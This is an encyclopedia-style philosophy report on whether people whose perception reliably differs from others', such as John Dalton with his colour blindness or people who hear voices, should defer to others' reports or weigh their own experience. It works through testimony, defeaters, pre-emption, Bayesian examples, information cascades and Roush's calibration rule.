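# Deferring to other people's reports when your own perception reliably differs from theirs

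## How a person's perception can reliably differ from other people's

What people perceive usually agrees with what others tell them. But some people perceive part of the world differently from nearly everyone around them, and in the same way every time. They may confuse colours that others can tell apart, hear voices when nobody has spoken, or smell something that nobody else in the room can smell. Whether they should believe other people instead of their own experience is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It draws on work about testimony (believing something on another person's word), disagreement, and when people should doubt their own faculties.

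### John Dalton's discovery

The English chemist John Dalton (1766–1844), best known for his atomic theory, made the first systematic study of such a difference, using himself as the subject. Franklin recounts in *John Dalton's eyes* that an interest in botany made Dalton pay attention to colours. When he asked people whether a flower was blue or pink, they thought he was joking. He believed the mismatch arose because other people named several colours badly. In a letter of 1794, he recalled having supposed that "we differed chiefly in words and not ideas".

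If one person calls a flower blue and another calls it pink, the exchange alone cannot settle whether they see different colours or use different names for the same one. Dalton found the evidence he needed by accident in the autumn of 1792, when he looked at a geranium by candlelight. Other people called the flower pink at any hour. To Dalton it was sky-blue by day, but by candlelight it had no blue in it and was what he called red. Only his brother saw the same change. A difference in vocabulary could not explain this, because someone who merely used the word "blue" for pink things would use it in both lights.

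Dalton then looked at sunlight through a prism and found two colours, or at most three, where most people distinguished six. He collected ribbons and wrote down what he would call each one by daylight and by candlelight. He had also read a letter of 1777 about Thomas Harris, a shoemaker of Maryport in Cumberland who could not distinguish colours. Harris was dead, but some of his brothers were alive, and Dalton sent a list of questions to an acquaintance in the town. One brother called roses sky-blue. When asked to pick the shade nearest to blood from a basket of wools, he chose a dark green. Dalton then sent a set of ribbons with his own opinion of each, and asked that the brother give his opinions before seeing Dalton's. If the brother had seen Dalton's first, his agreement would have been much weaker evidence.

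Dalton also avoided the trouble with colour words by using everyday objects as reference points, as *John Dalton and colour blindness* (Cliff, 2016) points out. He wrote that the face of a laurel leaf was a good match for a stick of red sealing wax. Saying that two things match doesn't require naming their colour, so anyone can hold the leaf against the wax and agree or disagree.

Dalton presented his findings to the Literary and Philosophical Society of Manchester in October 1794. He guessed that the jelly inside his eyes was tinted blue, and asked for his eyes to be examined after his death. The doctor who examined them in 1844 found the jelly clear, and saw no distortion of scarlet or green when he looked through one of the eyes. Researchers found the cause in 1995 by analysing DNA from the preserved tissue. *Visions of Dalton* (Housecroft and Constable, 2025) reports that Dalton lacked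 the gene for the pigment that responds to middle-wavelength, roughly green, light. Comparing reports had been enough for Dalton to learn that his perception differed from other people's and, in considerable detail, how it differed, but he was wrong about why.

### Kinds of difference

Dalton had established a reliable difference, meaning one that recurs in the same way under the same conditions. "Reliable" doesn't imply accuracy here, although philosophers often call a source reliable when it is mostly accurate. Reliable differences come in several kinds, which leave a person with quite different information for working out what is in front of them.

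Dalton's case was a lost discrimination, which is an inability to tell apart two things that others can. The leaf and the wax look different to most people, but by day they looked nearly the same to Dalton. When two things produce exactly the same experience in someone, that person can't work out from the experience alone which of them produced it.

A systematic shift does not remove information. A thermometer that reads three degrees high gives *e*(*s*) = *s* + 3, so it still ranks rooms correctly by warmth, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract three to correct it. Similarly, a person might find every room slightly colder than others do, by about the same amount each time. Hyperacusis, a hearing condition, is a clinical example. People who have it perceive sounds as very loud when others perceive them as moderately loud, according to *Hyperacusis Part 1* (2015).

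Hyperacusis fits the pattern only roughly, because specialists do not all define it by loudness. A definition quoted in Vinceslas (2025), on which hearing professionals reached 90% agreement, describes it as a reduced tolerance to sounds most people perceive as normal. A person could find a vacuum cleaner unbearable and still judge correctly how loud it is. She and her family would then disagree only about whether they can stand the sound. The same definition also covers sounds that seemed normal to the person before the condition began, so the comparison can be with her own earlier hearing instead of other people's.

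In a false alarm, the person perceives something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty house or a smell of burning when nothing is alight, so *e* occurs without *s*. Tinnitus, a ringing or hissing with no outside source, is probably the most familiar example. One person can have more than one kind of difference. Sheldrake, Diehl and Schaette (2015) note in *Audiometric characteristics of hyperacusis patients* that most people with hyperacusis also have tinnitus, while only 30–40% of people with tinnitus show symptoms of hyperacusis. When someone has both, their reports "that was loud" and "there is a ringing" are wrong in different ways, and a correction that suits the first will not fix the second.

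Some people detect more than others do. One person may smell a gas leak first, or hear a high whine from a charger that her colleagues cannot hear. This is the reverse of lost discrimination, because two different situations now produce the same experience for the majority. Unusual perception may also be a loss in one respect and a gain in another. *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency* (Almustanyir, 2025) mentions a hypothesis that colour-deficient people could once spot camouflaged objects better than others, which might help explain why the trait is so common.

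A person whose perception reliably differs from other people's is not necessarily wrong, because they may be more sensitive. A woman who smells a real gas leak and a man who smells gas that does not exist may each report a smell that nobody else in the room notices, and do so again the next week. Telling the two cases apart takes independent evidence of whether there is gas, such as a meter reading or a plumber's inspection, because the pattern of reports is the same in both. Consistent shifts in perception raise the same problem. If two thermometers always differ by three degrees, either could be faulty. Dalton joked about this in his letters to Maryport, writing that the colour-blind might prove numerous enough to convince their opponents that it was the opponents who saw things in the wrong light.

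### Colour vision deficiency

Dalton's condition is the best-studied reliable difference, and this report uses it as the standard example. The human retina normally has three types of cone, the receptor cells for colour, which respond most strongly to long, middle and short wavelengths of light. In the common red–green deficiencies, either the long-wavelength cones (the protan form) or the middle-wavelength cones (the deutan form) are missing or have altered sensitivity. People who lack one type are called dichromats, and those who have all three types but with one altered are called anomalous trichromats. Anomalous trichromats tend to make milder versions of the mistakes dichromats make.

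Most cases are inherited through the X chromosome. A man has only one X chromosome, so a single faulty copy of the gene is enough to affect him, whereas a woman normally needs two. Almustanyir gives the prevalence of red–green deficiency among people of Northern European descent as about 8% of men and 0.5% of women, with lower figures elsewhere: 2.2% of boys in a study in Durban, for instance. Eye disease, certain drugs and ageing can also damage colour vision later in life. Full dichromats are a minority of those affected. In European populations the altered middle-wavelength cone accounts for about 5% of people by itself, according to Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021), in *What is it like to be colour-blind?*, against roughly 1% for each of the two dichromatic forms. (These figures make sense only as shares of men, since the total for women is half a percent.)

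Many people with a colour vision deficiency do not know they have it. In a Nigerian study that Almustanyir cites, only 19.2% of affected students were aware of their deficiency. Shrestha and Pradhan (2022), in *Congenital Colour Vision Deficiency among Patients Attending Outpatient Department of Ophthalmology*, found that 8 of 14 affected patients at an eye clinic in Kathmandu were unaware of theirs, though this is a tiny sample. A medical article, *Colour Blindness in Theory and in Practice* (1920), offers an explanation that still seems right. A colour-blind man hears people talk of red and green just as they talk of blue and indigo, so he does not realise that they see a fundamental difference between the first two and almost none between the others. If he asks about it, they laugh at him.

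Language helps hide the difference. Colour-deficient people name colours less accurately than others, but Allen and colleagues call them "surprisingly proficient", especially when the coloured thing is large or they can look at it for longer. According to *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, dichromats learn basic colour terms from everyday objects, which differ in lightness as well as hue, rather than from the isolated points of light used in some colour vision tests. A colour-deficient child who hears grass, leaves and frogs called "green" can learn to use the word correctly with whatever cues her eyes supply, so her use of it already depends partly on other people's. When she says that the lawn is green, she may be reporting what she sees or repeating what everyone has told her about lawns, and she may not be able to tell which.

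People who can't make a perceptual distinction in some conditions may still make it in others. In *Visual Search in the Real World* (Kugler, 't Hart and colleagues, 2015), participants had seven minutes at a time to find a particular type of sweet among about 34,000 scattered over a meadow. When the targets were yellow, participants with colour vision deficiencies did about as well as the controls, finding 15.3 on average against 15.8. When the targets were red, they found 3.2 against 13.3. Eye-tracking traced most of this difficulty to peripheral vision, where red sweets didn't stand out from the grass. In the search for red, 42% of the controls' fixations on sweets landed on red ones, compared with 12% for the colour-deficient participants, hardly more than when colour did not matter. Yet when they looked straight at a red target they seldom passed it over, missing only half a target each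 on average. The groups were small (six people and seven), but a fourfold gap is hard to put down to chance. Such a person can often be trusted about the sweet he is looking at, but much less about whether there are others in the meadow.

### Reports, deferring and weighing

When Dalton said that a tablecloth was a dull brownish red and his friends said that it was green, they could have been describing either their own experiences or the cloth. "It looks brownish red to me" doesn't conflict with "it looks green to us", because each describes the speaker's experience, and all of them can be right. Only claims about the cloth itself, such as "it is brownish red", can conflict, so the question of whether Dalton should defer applies only to those. Whether there is a single fact about the cloth's colour is a further dispute, discussed in the case for standing by one's own experience. There is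 less room to doubt that such a fact exists when the disagreement is about a gas leak or a voice.

Even the first sort of claim is hard to state precisely. Allen and colleagues list several rival accounts of what red–green colour-blind people experience. On the standard view, reds and greens look grey to them. On another, they see none of the colours that other people see. On a third, they see blue, yellow, black, white and grey as everyone else does, but also a plain yellowishness that nobody with ordinary vision sees by itself. The philosopher Justin Broackes, who is colour-deficient himself, argues that they do see red and green in good conditions, and that in poor conditions the colour can look indeterminate until they have looked for longer. Dalton did not have to settle any of this to know that he differed, so a person can be certain of a difference and still be unable to say exactly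 what it is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" to mean any instance of one person telling another something, in or out of a courtroom. A report is a narrower kind of testimony, in which another person says what they perceive, or what is the case based on what they perceive. "I can smell gas" is a report, and so is "there's gas in here" from someone who has just sniffed the air.

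Deferring means adopting another person's report as your own belief and giving your own experience no weight on that question, whereas weighing means counting both in proportion to their reliability. The two can lead to the same belief, but they differ in what the person would have believed if her experience had been different. Someone who defers about the tablecloth would believe it was green however it looked to her. Someone who weighs might believe the same thing, but some other look, or some combination of look and lighting, would have left her less sure. If her experience carries no information about the question, its proportionate weight is zero, and weighing becomes deferring.

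Deferring to a report is also different from acting on it. Suppose a woman with a poor sense of smell is in the kitchen when her husband says he smells gas. She can leave the house while still thinking he is probably mistaken. If staying through a real leak would be 1,000 times as bad for her as the inconvenience of leaving, then leaving is the better choice whenever she puts the probability of a leak above 1 in 1,000. A person can also defer to a report without acting on it, as when a man fully accepts that his tie is green but wears it with a red shirt because he likes how they look together.

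Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe a report. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. They must come from perception, memory and inference. For example, she might reason that people have mostly told her the truth before, so this is probably true as well. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, think she has a presumptive right to believe what people tell her, much as she has a right to believe her senses, unless she has an undefeated defeater, meaning information that removes or weakens the support for the belief and that nothing else has answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the usual objections. Reductionism seems to require a stock of checked reports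 that a three-year-old cannot have, though three-year-olds surely learn things from their parents, while non-reductionism seems to permit believing a random blogger.

Someone whose perception reliably differs from other people's cannot meet the reductionist's demand in the obvious way. A colour-blind person, for instance, cannot check what others say about red and green by looking. She has to check indirectly, perhaps by asking people separately and seeing whether their answers agree, or by noticing that the berries others call red are the ones that taste ripe. Under non-reductionism she can skip this work at the start, but not once a conflict arises, because on both views a report provides no justification while it has an undefeated defeater. Her contrary experience looks like a defeater for the report, but her knowledge that she perceives such things differently looks like a defeater for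 that experience. Neither view of testimony, taken alone, settles whether she should accept the report or trust her experience.

A person may know that under certain conditions she perceives some kind of thing differently from other people, and that the difference is the same each time. When those conditions hold, something may seem true to her that the people around her report is false. What should she believe about it, and what should she do?

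## The case for deferring

One answer is that she should believe the people around her. If she knows her own perception goes wrong in a particular way, she has little reason to rely on it there, and their reports may be the best evidence she has left. People readily accept this when someone is ill, and Hume used illness as a comparison in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

### Hume on sound and defective organs

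Hume, writing about art, thought that beauty was a feeling in the person who looks or reads, and he wanted to explain how one person's taste could still be better than another's. He wrote that a man with a fever "would not insist on his palate as able to decide concerning flavours", and that a man with jaundice, which people believed made everything look yellow, would not claim to give a verdict on colours. "In each creature, there is a sound and a defective state", and only the sound state can supply a standard. Hume said that we call the colour a thing appears in daylight to a healthy eye its true colour, though he allowed that colour might be "merely a phantasm of the senses".

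Hume's interpreters dispute how far beauty resembles colour. One difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, is that calling a work beautiful is partly an endorsement, while observing that ice is cold is not. This dispute doesn't affect whether his remarks about the sick man's senses are correct.

They fit Dalton less well than they fit the sick. A man with a fever remembers what soup tasted like last week and expects it to taste that way again, so his own past experience gives him reason to doubt his present sense of taste. Dalton had never seen a geranium as other people saw it, so his only evidence that his eyes were unusual came from other people's reports and from experiments such as the one with the candle.

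Hume described how someone could come to accept a lifelong gap in their own perception. In his example, a bad critic is shown a general principle that he accepts from his own taste, and then shown that the same principle covers a case where he felt nothing. Hume thought the critic must then conclude that "the fault lies in himself". A woman with a weak sense of smell could reason the same way. She can smell sour milk when it is very sour, and she finds that whenever her husband says the milk has turned, she notices it herself a day later. The next time he says so and she smells nothing, she has good grounds to think that the milk is sour and she can't smell it yet.

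Hume thought the majority could be wrong, though. His standard was the judgment of people with sound sense organs, who may be a minority. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of good wine. One notices a slight taste of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume added that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but this would have been harder to prove.

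### The argument for deferring

As an argument about a person whose perception reliably differs, the case runs like this:

1. She knows that her perception of this kind of thing misleads her in these conditions.
2. She has no comparable reason to distrust the other people's perception of it.
3. Nothing else she knows favours her experience over their report.
4. So their report should settle what she believes.

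A colour-deficient man frying a burger can't tell pink meat from brown. His wife looks at it and says it is still pink in the middle. He knows he gets this wrong, has no reason to think she does, and has no other evidence, so he should believe her and keep cooking.

Any of the premises can fail. You may know that you differ from other people without knowing that you are the one who is misled, just as you can know that the two thermometers always disagree by three degrees without knowing which is wrong. The other people may be unable to perceive the thing, perhaps because they are wearing headphones. Or there may be further evidence, such as a meter that registers gas when only one person can smell it. But if the independence principle is right, she can't count the disputed experience itself as evidence that her senses are working this time. Likewise, the man with the burger can't use the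 fact that it looks brown to him as evidence that he is seeing its color correctly.

The word "misleads" is also somewhat imprecise, because someone who knows the size of a systematic shift can correct for it. The next section discusses this recalibration. The argument is strongest where no such correction is available. That is true when someone can no longer tell two things apart, and nearly true when false alarms are so frequent that the experience hardly depends on what is there.

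### A wall under a red light

This argument also applies to people with ordinary perception. Suppose you see a wall that looks red and then learn that a red light is shining on it. You stop treating how it looks as a reason to think it is red, and if someone who saw it in daylight tells you it is white, you believe them.

The standard account of such cases comes from the philosopher John Pollock. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath 2021) sets out his view and partly criticises it. Pollock distinguished a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think that a belief is false, from an *undercutting* defeater, which is a reason to think that you might be having the same experience even if the belief were false. The red light is an undercutting defeater because the wall may be red, but it would look red under that light even if it weren't.

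If someone sometimes hears voices when nobody has spoken, her history of false alarms is the undercutter, and a bystander's "nobody said anything" is a rebutter. She needs both to conclude that nobody spoke. Her history alone would leave her with no view about whether anyone did, just as the red light leaves you with no view about the wall. The bystander's denial gives her a reason to believe that nobody spoke, and her experience, weakened by her history, is not enough to outweigh it.

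Doubt about one's own reasoning is different and more puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, wondering whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads her gauges and maps and calculates that she does, a conclusion her evidence strongly supports. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

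After learning about the red light, you can still think that a wall's looking red is normally a good reason to believe it is red, and that you responded to that reason properly. Aisha, however, has to doubt whether the gauges ever supported her conclusion. Yet they do support it, so if she lowers her confidence, she sets aside good evidence that she still has. Some philosophers find this so odd that they deny the risk of hypoxia should change her belief about the fuel. Some of them think she should stay confident while believing that her evidence probably doesn't support her conclusion. Others think she should dismiss the warning altogether.

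The man with the burger can defer without taking a side in that debate, because his case differs from Aisha's. The philosopher David Christensen has pointed out that someone reading Aisha's dials from the safety of the ground would have no reason to doubt what they indicate. But if Dalton tells a friend that a tablecloth looks brownish red to him, the friend learns almost nothing about whether it is red or green. Dalton's experience is poor evidence on that question for anyone, just as the wall's appearance under the red light is poor evidence of its color.

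Undercutting also works in one direction. The red light gives you no reason to doubt a belief that the wall is *not* red, a feature that Joshua DiPaolo uses to separate such cases from Aisha's, since hypoxia would cast doubt on whatever she had concluded. In the same way, a woman who sometimes hears voices that aren't there has no reason, so far, to distrust herself when she hears nothing. She should defer about the voices and can keep her own opinion about the silences. (The line between the two kinds of doubt can blur in practice. A high fever may disturb a man's thinking as well as his palate.)

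People can be wrong about which sense they are using. In a case McGrath adapts from Scott Sturgeon, a milk taster thinks she judges milk by its taste but actually goes entirely by smell. Somebody tells her, falsely, that she is hallucinating a smell. Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing that the milk is fine, because as far as she knows, smell has nothing to do with her judgment. If she had known she was relying on smell, her belief would have lost its support. McGrath concludes that there is a third kind of defeater, a reason to think that your belief has an unreliable basis, which can count against the belief even when you have misidentified its basis.

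The colour-deficient woman who calls the lawn green may be in a similar position. If she believes it only because everyone has told her that lawns are green, failing a colour vision test doesn't weaken her real reason. But if she thinks she is going by her eyes, the result gives her a reason to doubt the belief until she works out where it came from.

### Pre-emption and the total evidence

The argument so far shows at most that her experience has lost most of its force, whereas deferring means giving it no weight at all. The best-known defence of that stronger policy comes from legal philosophy. Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's requirement replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts someone as an authority in a domain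 if a conscientious person would let them "stand in for" her in trying to get at the truth there. The fact that the authority believes something then "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", which is called pre-emption. Unlike Raz's version, which excludes only the reasons that conflict with what the authority requires, Zagzebski's excludes the reasons on both sides.

The main reason defenders give for setting aside your own perception is accuracy. If a colour-deficient gardener can tell whether a tomato is ripe 70% of the time, her neighbour can do it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 100 tomatoes they will both be right about 63 and both wrong about 3. They will disagree about the other 34, and the neighbour will be right about 27 of those. If the gardener always defers to him, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own opinion in a third of the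 disagreements, without being able to tell which ones she is right about, she gets about 83. She does best by always deferring, because he is usually right when they disagree.

Critics reply that she should use her total evidence, which includes both the neighbour's word and her own impression. In the tomato example, when she and the neighbour agree, they are right 63 times out of 66, or 95% of the time. When they disagree, he is right 27 times out of 34, or 79%. If she lets his word replace her impression, she will be 90% confident in both situations, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. A common measure of inaccuracy is the average squared distance between her confidence and the truth. Using all her evidence reduces this slightly, from 0.090 under pre-emption to 0.084, even though she still always sides with her neighbour. The accuracy argument therefore supports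 taking his side, but not ignoring her own impression when deciding how confident to be.

Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that pre-emption gives problematic results when a person already holds the same belief as the authority. Even if she had a good reason for the belief, pre-emption requires her to stop relying on that reason once she learns that an expert agrees. Defenders reply that an expert has usually considered a layperson's reason already, so adding it to the expert's verdict would count the same evidence twice.

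In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann give pre-emption a related foundation. They argue that a layperson who learns what an authority believes typically gets good reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. This reason completely undercuts her own evaluation, so she should no longer rely directly on her evidence. If they are right, pre-emption is a form of ordinary defeat.

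Neither argument transfers easily to perception. A doctor who reads a patient's test results has the patient's evidence and understands it better. A bystander who says "I can't hear anyone" has listened for himself, but he doesn't have the voice hearer's experience and so hasn't evaluated it. His report is a second measurement, which the voice hearer can consider alongside her own experience without counting anything twice. Only what she knows about her own false alarms can undercut that experience. Pre-emption therefore looks better suited to experts than to bystanders.

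Pre-emption has limits even with experts. In a standard objection, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. The patient obviously shouldn't believe this is good for him. Defenders can reply that he should stop judging the doctor reliable on this point, and so has no authority to defer to. That seems right, but he reaches that conclusion by using his own knowledge of pills, which pre-emption was supposed to exclude. Several philosophers have since defended weaker versions. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some of these can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what would follow from giving up pre-emption, including whether people would still have positive duties towards those who know better.

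### How far a denial should move a voice hearer

How much the dispute matters in practice depends on the numbers. Suppose a woman in a room with other people hears a voice. Before she heard it, she thought it as likely as not that someone would speak, so her odds were 1:1. She detects real voices 95% of the time (her hit rate) and hears a voice 20% of the time when there is none (her false alarm rate). Hearing a voice is therefore 95/20 = 4.75 times as probable if there is one than if there isn't, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying her old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 4.75:1, or a probability of about 83%.

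A bystander says that nobody spoke. In this example, bystanders deny a real voice 10% of the time and an unreal one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a denial is 10/95, or about 0.105. Her odds that the voice was real fall from 4.75:1 to 4.75 × 0.105 = 0.5:1, a probability of 33%. If a second bystander who listened independently also denies it, the odds fall to about 0.05:1, a probability of 5%.

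She has used her own experience throughout, and has still come round to the bystanders' view. If she had deferred completely and ignored the voice, she would have gone from 50% to 1%. There is hardly any practical difference between 5% and 1% about whether somebody spoke, which is why deferring seems such good advice for her. A hearer with a false alarm rate of 1% is in another situation altogether:

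| Hearer's false alarm rate | After hearing the voice | After one denial | After two denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 51% |

If the woman's false alarm rate is 95%, she hears voices equally often whether or not anyone is speaking, so weighing her own perception against other people's reports gives the same result as deferring to them. If the rate is 1%, the same two denials leave her thinking that the voice was slightly more likely to be real than not. If she deferred, her confidence that it was real would drop to 1%, and she would be ignoring very good evidence from her own hearing.

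The starting odds matter too. If the woman is alone in a locked house and puts the odds of a real voice at 1:100 beforehand, her 20% false alarm rate means she should be less than 5% confident that a voice she hears is real, even with no one there to contradict her. In a busy office, where she might start at 9:1, two denials would leave her 32% confident.

Psychologists have measured false alarm rates, though only in the laboratory. Moseley, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2022), in *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Cognitive Mechanisms*, played people 80 bursts of noise, 48 of which contained a short clip of speech, and asked after each one whether speech had been present. One group consisted of 26 people from spiritualist communities who regularly heard voices and had no psychiatric diagnosis. They reported speech in 20.4% of the bursts that had none, against 11.4% for people who did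 not hear voices. Among patients with psychosis who heard voices the figure was 40.5%, against 25.2% for their comparison group. (The researchers set the volume separately for the older spiritualists and the younger patients, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable with each other.)

The 20% in the example is close to the spiritualists' average, but it shouldn't be read as an everyday rate. The task was deliberately hard, with some clips so faint that only a quarter of pilot listeners heard them, and pressing "yes" after a burst of hiss doesn't require an experience as clear as hearing someone call your name in a quiet kitchen. The spiritualists' rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's rate. People who didn't hear voices had many false alarms too, so bystanders in a noisy place may be less reliable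 than they are in the example.

The likelihood ratio depends on hits as well as false alarms. Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus (2026), in *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, combined 15 studies with 1,391 participants and found that people with hallucinatory experiences were more inclined to say a voice was present. Among people without a psychiatric diagnosis, more such experiences went with more hits as well as more false alarms. Their ability to tell speech from noise was only slightly lower. Someone who hears voices that aren't there may therefore catch some real ones that others miss, so she can't use her false alarms alone to work out how far to defer.

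### Bystanders who copy one another

A person who can't check what others tell her may have to take much of it on trust. In *The Social Virtue of Blind Deference*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this need not be a fault. He imagines Larry, who believes everything he hears. The people Larry consults are reliable on the matters he asks them about, and would still have been reliable if things had gone a little differently. So Larry's beliefs are mostly true, and could not easily have been false. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Larry has an intellectual virtue, but owes it more to his surroundings than to anything in his own mind. A colour-blind child who defers to a family with ordinary colour vision is in much the same position, and benefits from it.

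If Larry lived among people like himself, the arrangement would fail, because everyone would be repeating each other and nobody would have looked. The same thing can happen to the voice hearer on a small scale. Her estimate that the voice was real fell from 33% to 5% on the assumption that the second bystander had listened for himself. If he simply repeated what the first one said, he would have denied the voice whether it was real or not, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her estimate should stay at 33%. If there is an even chance that he was copying, it should fall to about 22%. Ten independent denials would put the chance of a real voice below one in a billion, but if nine of the ten people copied the first, it would stay at 33%.

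Bystanders can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If a woman hears a high whine from a charger and ten older colleagues can't, all ten may have listened carefully and answered honestly but missed it because high-frequency hearing declines with age. After one of them says there is no whine, the other nine reports add very little evidence.

Copying can be reasonable for each person who does it. Suppose someone has spoken, and twenty bystanders say aloud in turn whether they think so. Each starts with odds of 1:1, combines what they heard with the earlier answers, and gives whichever answer seems likelier. A bystander has a 90% chance of hearing a voice if someone spoke and a 5% chance of hearing one if nobody did, so hearing it multiplies the odds by 18 and not hearing it multiplies them by about 0.105. The first bystander misses the voice and says no. If the second heard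 it, her odds are about 1.9:1, and she says yes. But if she missed it too, she says no, and the third bystander's odds are only about 1:5 even if he heard the voice, so he says no either way. The fourth can work out that the third would have said no whatever he heard, so she learns nothing from his answer and is in the same position as he was, as is everyone after her.

Economists call this an information cascade. It starts whenever the first two people both miss the voice, which happens one time in a hundred. All twenty people then wrongly say there was no voice, though about sixteen of them heard it. If they had all reported what they heard, the chance of all twenty being wrong would have been one in a hundred billion billion. Each person deferred sensibly, but their report then gave the others no information about what they had heard.

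The voice hearer should treat those twenty denials as two. If her false alarm rate is 20%, the probability that the voice was real is 5%, and she has good reason to defer. If her rate is 1%, the probability is 51%, even though everyone else in the room denies hearing it. She would do better to collect independent opinions, as Dalton did with his ribbons. If she asks each bystander privately what they heard, not what they concluded, about sixteen will say they heard a voice.

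## The case for correcting and weighing one's own perception

Someone who defers gives up anything she could have learned from her own perception. She loses nothing if her experience is unrelated to what is in front of her, but perception that reliably differs from other people's is seldom that uninformative. If her perception is wrong in the same way each time, she can find out how, and then use a misleading experience to work out what is probably there.

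### A sense that is usually wrong

Suppose a woman plays a video game with her headphones on backwards, so that footsteps on the left sound as if they are on the right. Because she also mishears now and then, her impression of the side is correct 10% of the time. A friend listening through poor speakers gets the side right 80% of the time. She hears footsteps that seem to come from the left, and he also says they are on the left.

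She should conclude that the footsteps are on the right, assuming she thought the two sides equally likely beforehand and her mistakes are unrelated to her friend's. Her impression of "left" is one-ninth (10/90) as probable if they are on the left as if they are on the right. Her friend's report is four times (80/20) as probable if they are on the left. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4:9 that they are on the left, so the probability that they are on the right is 9/13, or 69%. If she had deferred to her friend, through pre-emption or in any other way, she would have been 80% sure of the less likely side.

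Over many rounds, she would be right 80% of the time by deferring to her friend and 90% of the time by choosing the side opposite to the one she seems to hear. His reports still help her judge how sure to be. When he also names that opposite side, she can be 97% sure he is right.

Now suppose the headphones play the same sound into both ears. Her impression of the side is then correct half the time, so its likelihood ratio is 1. She should be 80% confident in whatever her friend says, just as if she had deferred.

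| How often her impression is correct | Probability of left if she hears "left" and he says "left" | Probability of left if she hears "left" and he says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 69% |

When a question has two possible answers, an impression that is correct 10% of the time is as useful to a perceiver as one that is correct 90% of the time, provided she knows which she has. An impression that is correct 50% of the time is worthless. Headphones that play the same sound into both ears remove the difference between left and right, so she needs someone else's report. Reversed headphones and systematic shifts preserve the information, so she can make the correction herself.

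Changing the conditions sometimes lets a person tell apart things that otherwise look the same to them. A pink geranium looked blue to Dalton in daylight but not by candlelight. If flowers that other people called blue still looked blue to him by candlelight, he could have used a candle to sort the pink ones from the blue ones without asking anybody.

### Roush's rule

Few people have a sense that is wrong nine times out of ten. It is more common to be somewhat overconfident in a sense, and then it is hard to know how much to lower one's confidence. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush has proposed a general rule for this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, she describes it as a graded version of a simpler idea, that if you knew someone's beliefs were always false, you could get a true one by negating whatever they said.

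Suppose a woman often smells burning when nothing is burning. For a year, whenever she wonders whether something is burning, she writes down how sure she is and then goes to look. Something was burning 40% of the times she felt 90% sure, and 15% of the times she felt only 10% sure. These are two points on her *calibration curve*, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true for each level of confidence she has in it.

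Write *q* for the claim that something is burning, P for her confidence, and PR for objective probability. A point on the curve is then

PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*

which means that when she is confident in *q* to degree *x*, the objective probability of *q* is *y*. Roush's rule, which she calls Cal, is that a person who knows this should be confident in *q* to degree *y*:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

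So the next time the woman feels 90% sure that something is burning, she should lower her confidence to 40%, and the next time she feels 10% sure, she should raise it to 15%. Roush calls the version that covers this change over time Re-Cal. It adds only the standard assumption that when people learn something, they should adopt the confidence they previously had *conditional* on it.

A strong impression of burning should still worry the woman more than a faint one, at 40% instead of 15%. Even if she knew her whole curve, she would need the impression to know which point on it to use. Correction can also raise confidence. Roush mentions people whose upbringing has made them less confident than they are reliable. A colour-deficient man whose family has laughed at his colour judgments since childhood may also doubt his judgments of blue and yellow, though he sees those colours well. If he checks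 and finds that he is nearly always right about them, he should become more confident.

A person can be calibrated without perceiving well. A forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day, equal to the share of days on which it rains, is calibrated but useless. Roush uses this example in a footnote to explain why she works with the whole curve instead of a single calibration score. Likewise, a man who can't tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones could say "50%" about each tomato in a crate where half are ripe and be perfectly calibrated, but he would still have to ask somebody which ones to pick.

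### Deriving the rule

Cal rests on the Principal Principle, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. If you know that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else about how it will land, you should be 70% confident that it will land heads. In symbols, P(*q* | Ch(*q*) = *y*) = *y*, where Ch is chance. Roush extends the principle from chance to any objective probability, and then argues as follows:

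1. The woman is confident in *q* to degree *x*, so P(*q*) = *x*.
2. She learns the matching point on her curve, PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*.
3. Putting these together, she infers that the objective probability of *q* is *y*, or PR(*q*) = *y*.
4. By the extended Principal Principle, P(*q* | PR(*q*) = *y*) = *y*.
5. So her confidence in *q*, given both of the things she knows, should be *y*, which is Cal.

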